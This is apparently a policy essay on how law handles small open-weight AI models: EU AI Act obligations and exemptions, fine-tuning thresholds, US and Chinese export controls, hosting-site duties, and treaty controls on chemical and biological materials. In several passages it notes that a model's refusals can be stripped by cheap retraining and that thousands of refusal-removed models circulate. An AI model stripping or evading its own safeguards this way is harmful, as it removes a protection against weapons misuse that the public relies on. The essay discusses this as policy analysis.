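
The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call computation an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Developers can estimate it easily, though, even before training starts. It is a sensible way to find the most capable models, but a poor guide to how many facts a model can recall. A mixture-of-experts model such as Gemma 4 26B A4B uses only about 4 billion parameters per token, so on 15 trillion tokens the formula gives 3.6 × 10²³ operations, fewer than for the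 7-billion-parameter model above. Yet Li found that total parameters predict how many facts such a model recalls better than the parameters used per token do. The formula also omits the computation that went into a larger model whose outputs a small one learned from.

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria in the Commission's *Recital 111* include the quality or size of the training data, the tools the model can use and its number of users. A small model is most likely to qualify through its number of users. A report by the JRC, the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure a model's "reach", because some risks, such as bias, grow with use even if the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. That reasoning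 applies better to bias than to weapons, because once a small model is widely used, further downloads add little to the chance of an attack.

### What the developer of a small model owes in the EU

The guidelines use a second, lower figure to decide which models the rules cover at all. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The 1-billion-parameter model in the table is just below that figure, and the other three qualify. The figure is only indicative, so the Commission can exempt a model above it or cover one below it.

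The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for developers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk.

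So the developer of a typical small open-weight model has to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary. The summary might reveal that the developer used a large chemistry collection, but it is unlikely to show how many hazardous documents the collection contained. Only developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold must evaluate them and reduce their risks.

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it without payment. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, and so does a requirement that companies with many users buy a separate licence. But the Commission allows proportionate safety terms, such as a ban on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, and it lets developers verify users if the checks do not discriminate unfairly. A developer could therefore forbid weapons work and check who downloads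 the model without losing the exemption, though neither step would bind someone who gets a copy from another user.

Specialised models can fall outside the rules altogether. The guidelines list systems that only play chess or only predict the weather as examples of models that are not general-purpose, even if their training took 10²⁴ operations. By the same reasoning, the rules probably would not cover a model that only predicts DNA sequences, such as Evo 2, although many biosecurity researchers worry more about such models than about small chatbots.

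Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the AI Act's rules, according to its *General FAQ*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but doing so would not remove copies that people have already saved.

### Retraining someone else's model

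A person who fine-tunes a public model usually has none of these duties. The guidelines treat them as the provider of a new model if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, that threshold is about 5 trillion tokens of fine-tuning. A fine-tuner who doesn't know the original computation and can't estimate it can use a third of 10²³ operations instead, or about 800 billion tokens for a model of that size. Even above the threshold, the fine-tuner has to document only the changes and the new data.

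The Commission chose a third of the original training as its threshold because it expects that much retraining to change a model significantly. That is reasonable for general ability but wrong for safeguards, because removing refusals takes far less retraining. Even the longest retraining that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training.

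The Commission could in principle act anyway, since the one-third figure is indicative and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But it would first have to find whoever made the change. The Act also may not apply to a hobbyist who shares an altered copy, because it covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

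### Proposals for open weights

Several proposals would go further than current law.

| Proposal | Effect on a small model not yet published | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for weights | Could delay or stop publication, if the rule covered small models | None |
| Duties on sites that host models | Could require checks before a file goes online | Could make copies harder to find |
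| Graded openness | Could hold the weights back until testers finish | None |
| A legal duty to reduce risk | Could require filtering or testing | None, unless users switch to a safer version |

Export controls have had their most dramatic effect on hosted models. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. No government could have Gemma 4 switched off this way, because it does not depend on a central service.

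Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if applied at the right points. For large models, these could include the chips and data centres needed to run them. A small model runs on a laptop, so an export licence could make much difference only before publication.

Even that point raises legal problems. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that officials designed export controls for goods, software and technical information crossing a border, and that what counts as exporting an AI model is unsettled. An earlier US rule on exporting model weights exempted open ones. The forum essay *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the Commerce Department judged at the time that the benefits of publishing open weights outweighed the risks. The department began withdrawing the whole rule in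 May 2025. The essay also argues that courts treat computer code as protected speech, so a rule requiring permission to publish weights would face very demanding review. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that export controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. It also argues that the controls would do little about domestic misuse, because an attacker in the developer's own country does not need the model to be exported.

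National rules also don't apply to other countries' models. If the United States restricted its own small models, people could still download Alibaba's Qwen models, which had passed a billion downloads by mid-2026 and were the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including the weights of advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The parameter threshold is about 74 times the size of Qwen3.8 27B. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the rankings would cover usage as well as performance, so a very popular small model might be restricted.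 It also reports that the size threshold applies to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or public safety, so the draft may be narrower than Shivam's account suggests.

The Chinese controls would exempt technology already in the public domain, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. The ministries were taking comments until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the controls were announced (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

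Duties on hosting sites are the only proposal in the table that could affect copies already in circulation. Under the EU guidelines, the provider is whoever uploads their model, not the site that stores it. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching a term for versions with their refusals removed, though many are probably copies of the same model in different formats. Taking these models down would hinder people who cannot remove refusals themselves, although uploaders could move to another site. It would also inconvenience researchers, who need such versions to measure what a model knows, but a rule that gave vetted researchers access would avoid some of that inconvenience.

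The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, includes distributors, along with developers and governments, among the groups whose mistakes could contribute to an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen. In November, the UN's disarmament research institute published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which examines the spread of open models among malicious groups and why policy has not kept pace.

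Özcan and colleagues propose graded openness, under which developers would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. They address investors, testing institutes and security agencies as well as developers. Whether a small model would pass depends on what "mitigated" means. None would pass if it means safeguards that survive retraining, but most would if it means that the release adds little to what people can already do.

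### The industry's case against restriction

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, help people find and fix weaknesses, and give defenders tools comparable to those attackers use.

The argument about defenders is strongest in cybersecurity, which is where the companies made it. A defender who uses a model to find a software flaw can often fix it within days. Defending against a pathogen or a toxic chemical requires vaccines, detectors, protective equipment and trained staff, and a small model contributes little to any of them. Better arguments for releasing small models are privacy, cost and the weak evidence that restricting them would prevent harm.

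Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter. In a post days later, he disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, saying he thought the opposite was at least as likely. Research on filtering partly supports both sides. Filtered models withstand far more retraining than models with other safeguards, but someone with suitable data could probably still restore the missing knowledge cheaply. Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and several signatories publish open ones or sell the chips that run them.

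MacCarthy writes that the industry campaign was aimed at officials who had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. He agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt open models from a duty to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This answers the letter well, because arguments against a ban don't show that testing is unnecessary. The difficulty is setting a duty that developers of small models can afford to meet.

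### Controls on materials

A model cannot supply ingredients, equipment or live organisms. Controls on these work the same way whether someone consulted a small model, a large one or a library, including when the model was published years ago.

In chemistry, the main control is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that 193 countries have joined. Members must write its ban into their criminal law, declare certain plants that handle listed chemicals, and admit OPCW inspectors. National rules also control sales of precursors, the ingredients for making a dangerous chemical. Depending on the country and the chemical, a seller may need a licence, or have to verify the buyer and report suspicious orders. More than 40 governments also coordinate their export licensing for chemicals, organisms and equipment through the Australia Group.

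The size of the legitimate trade weakens controls on chemicals. Many precursors are ordinary industrial goods, so suspicious orders are hard to pick out and tight restrictions would burden thousands of businesses. The treaty's inspection system was also designed mainly for governments' weapons programmes, so stopping a small group depends more on suppliers and the police.

Biology also has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectorate. Limits on quantity would not help much because organisms reproduce, so controls focus on who can get a first sample. Laboratories restrict access to dangerous pathogens, and companies that make DNA to order can check each request against the sequences of known threats and verify the customer's identity. This gene synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice, and the least careful supplier limits how much protection it gives.

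RAND has proposed a strategy against a pandemic-scale biological attack that combines four layers:

1. Manage access to information, through model safeguards and programmes for approved users.
2. Keep attackers from getting materials, for example through gene synthesis screening.
3. Detect misuse early, through real-time monitoring.
4. Respond quickly and identify who was responsible, which may deter others.

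Publishing weights mainly weakens the first layer, the model's own safeguards. Steph Guerra of RAND thinks these might stop a lone actor but would not slow a state with a weapons programme. Safeguards therefore help most against lone actors, who can avoid them by using a small model without refusals. Publication also prevents any monitoring that relies on a company seeing its users' requests. Screening, monitoring outside the model and the response to an attack remain in place.

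RAND designed the strategy for biology, and its later layers would do less against a chemical attack. An infection takes days to develop and may spread from person to person, so early detection gives doctors time to treat people and contain the outbreak. Many toxic chemicals injure people within minutes or hours, too soon for detection to prevent most of the harm, although the injuries do not spread. Protection against chemical attacks therefore depends more on controlling precursors and noticing suspicious purchases.
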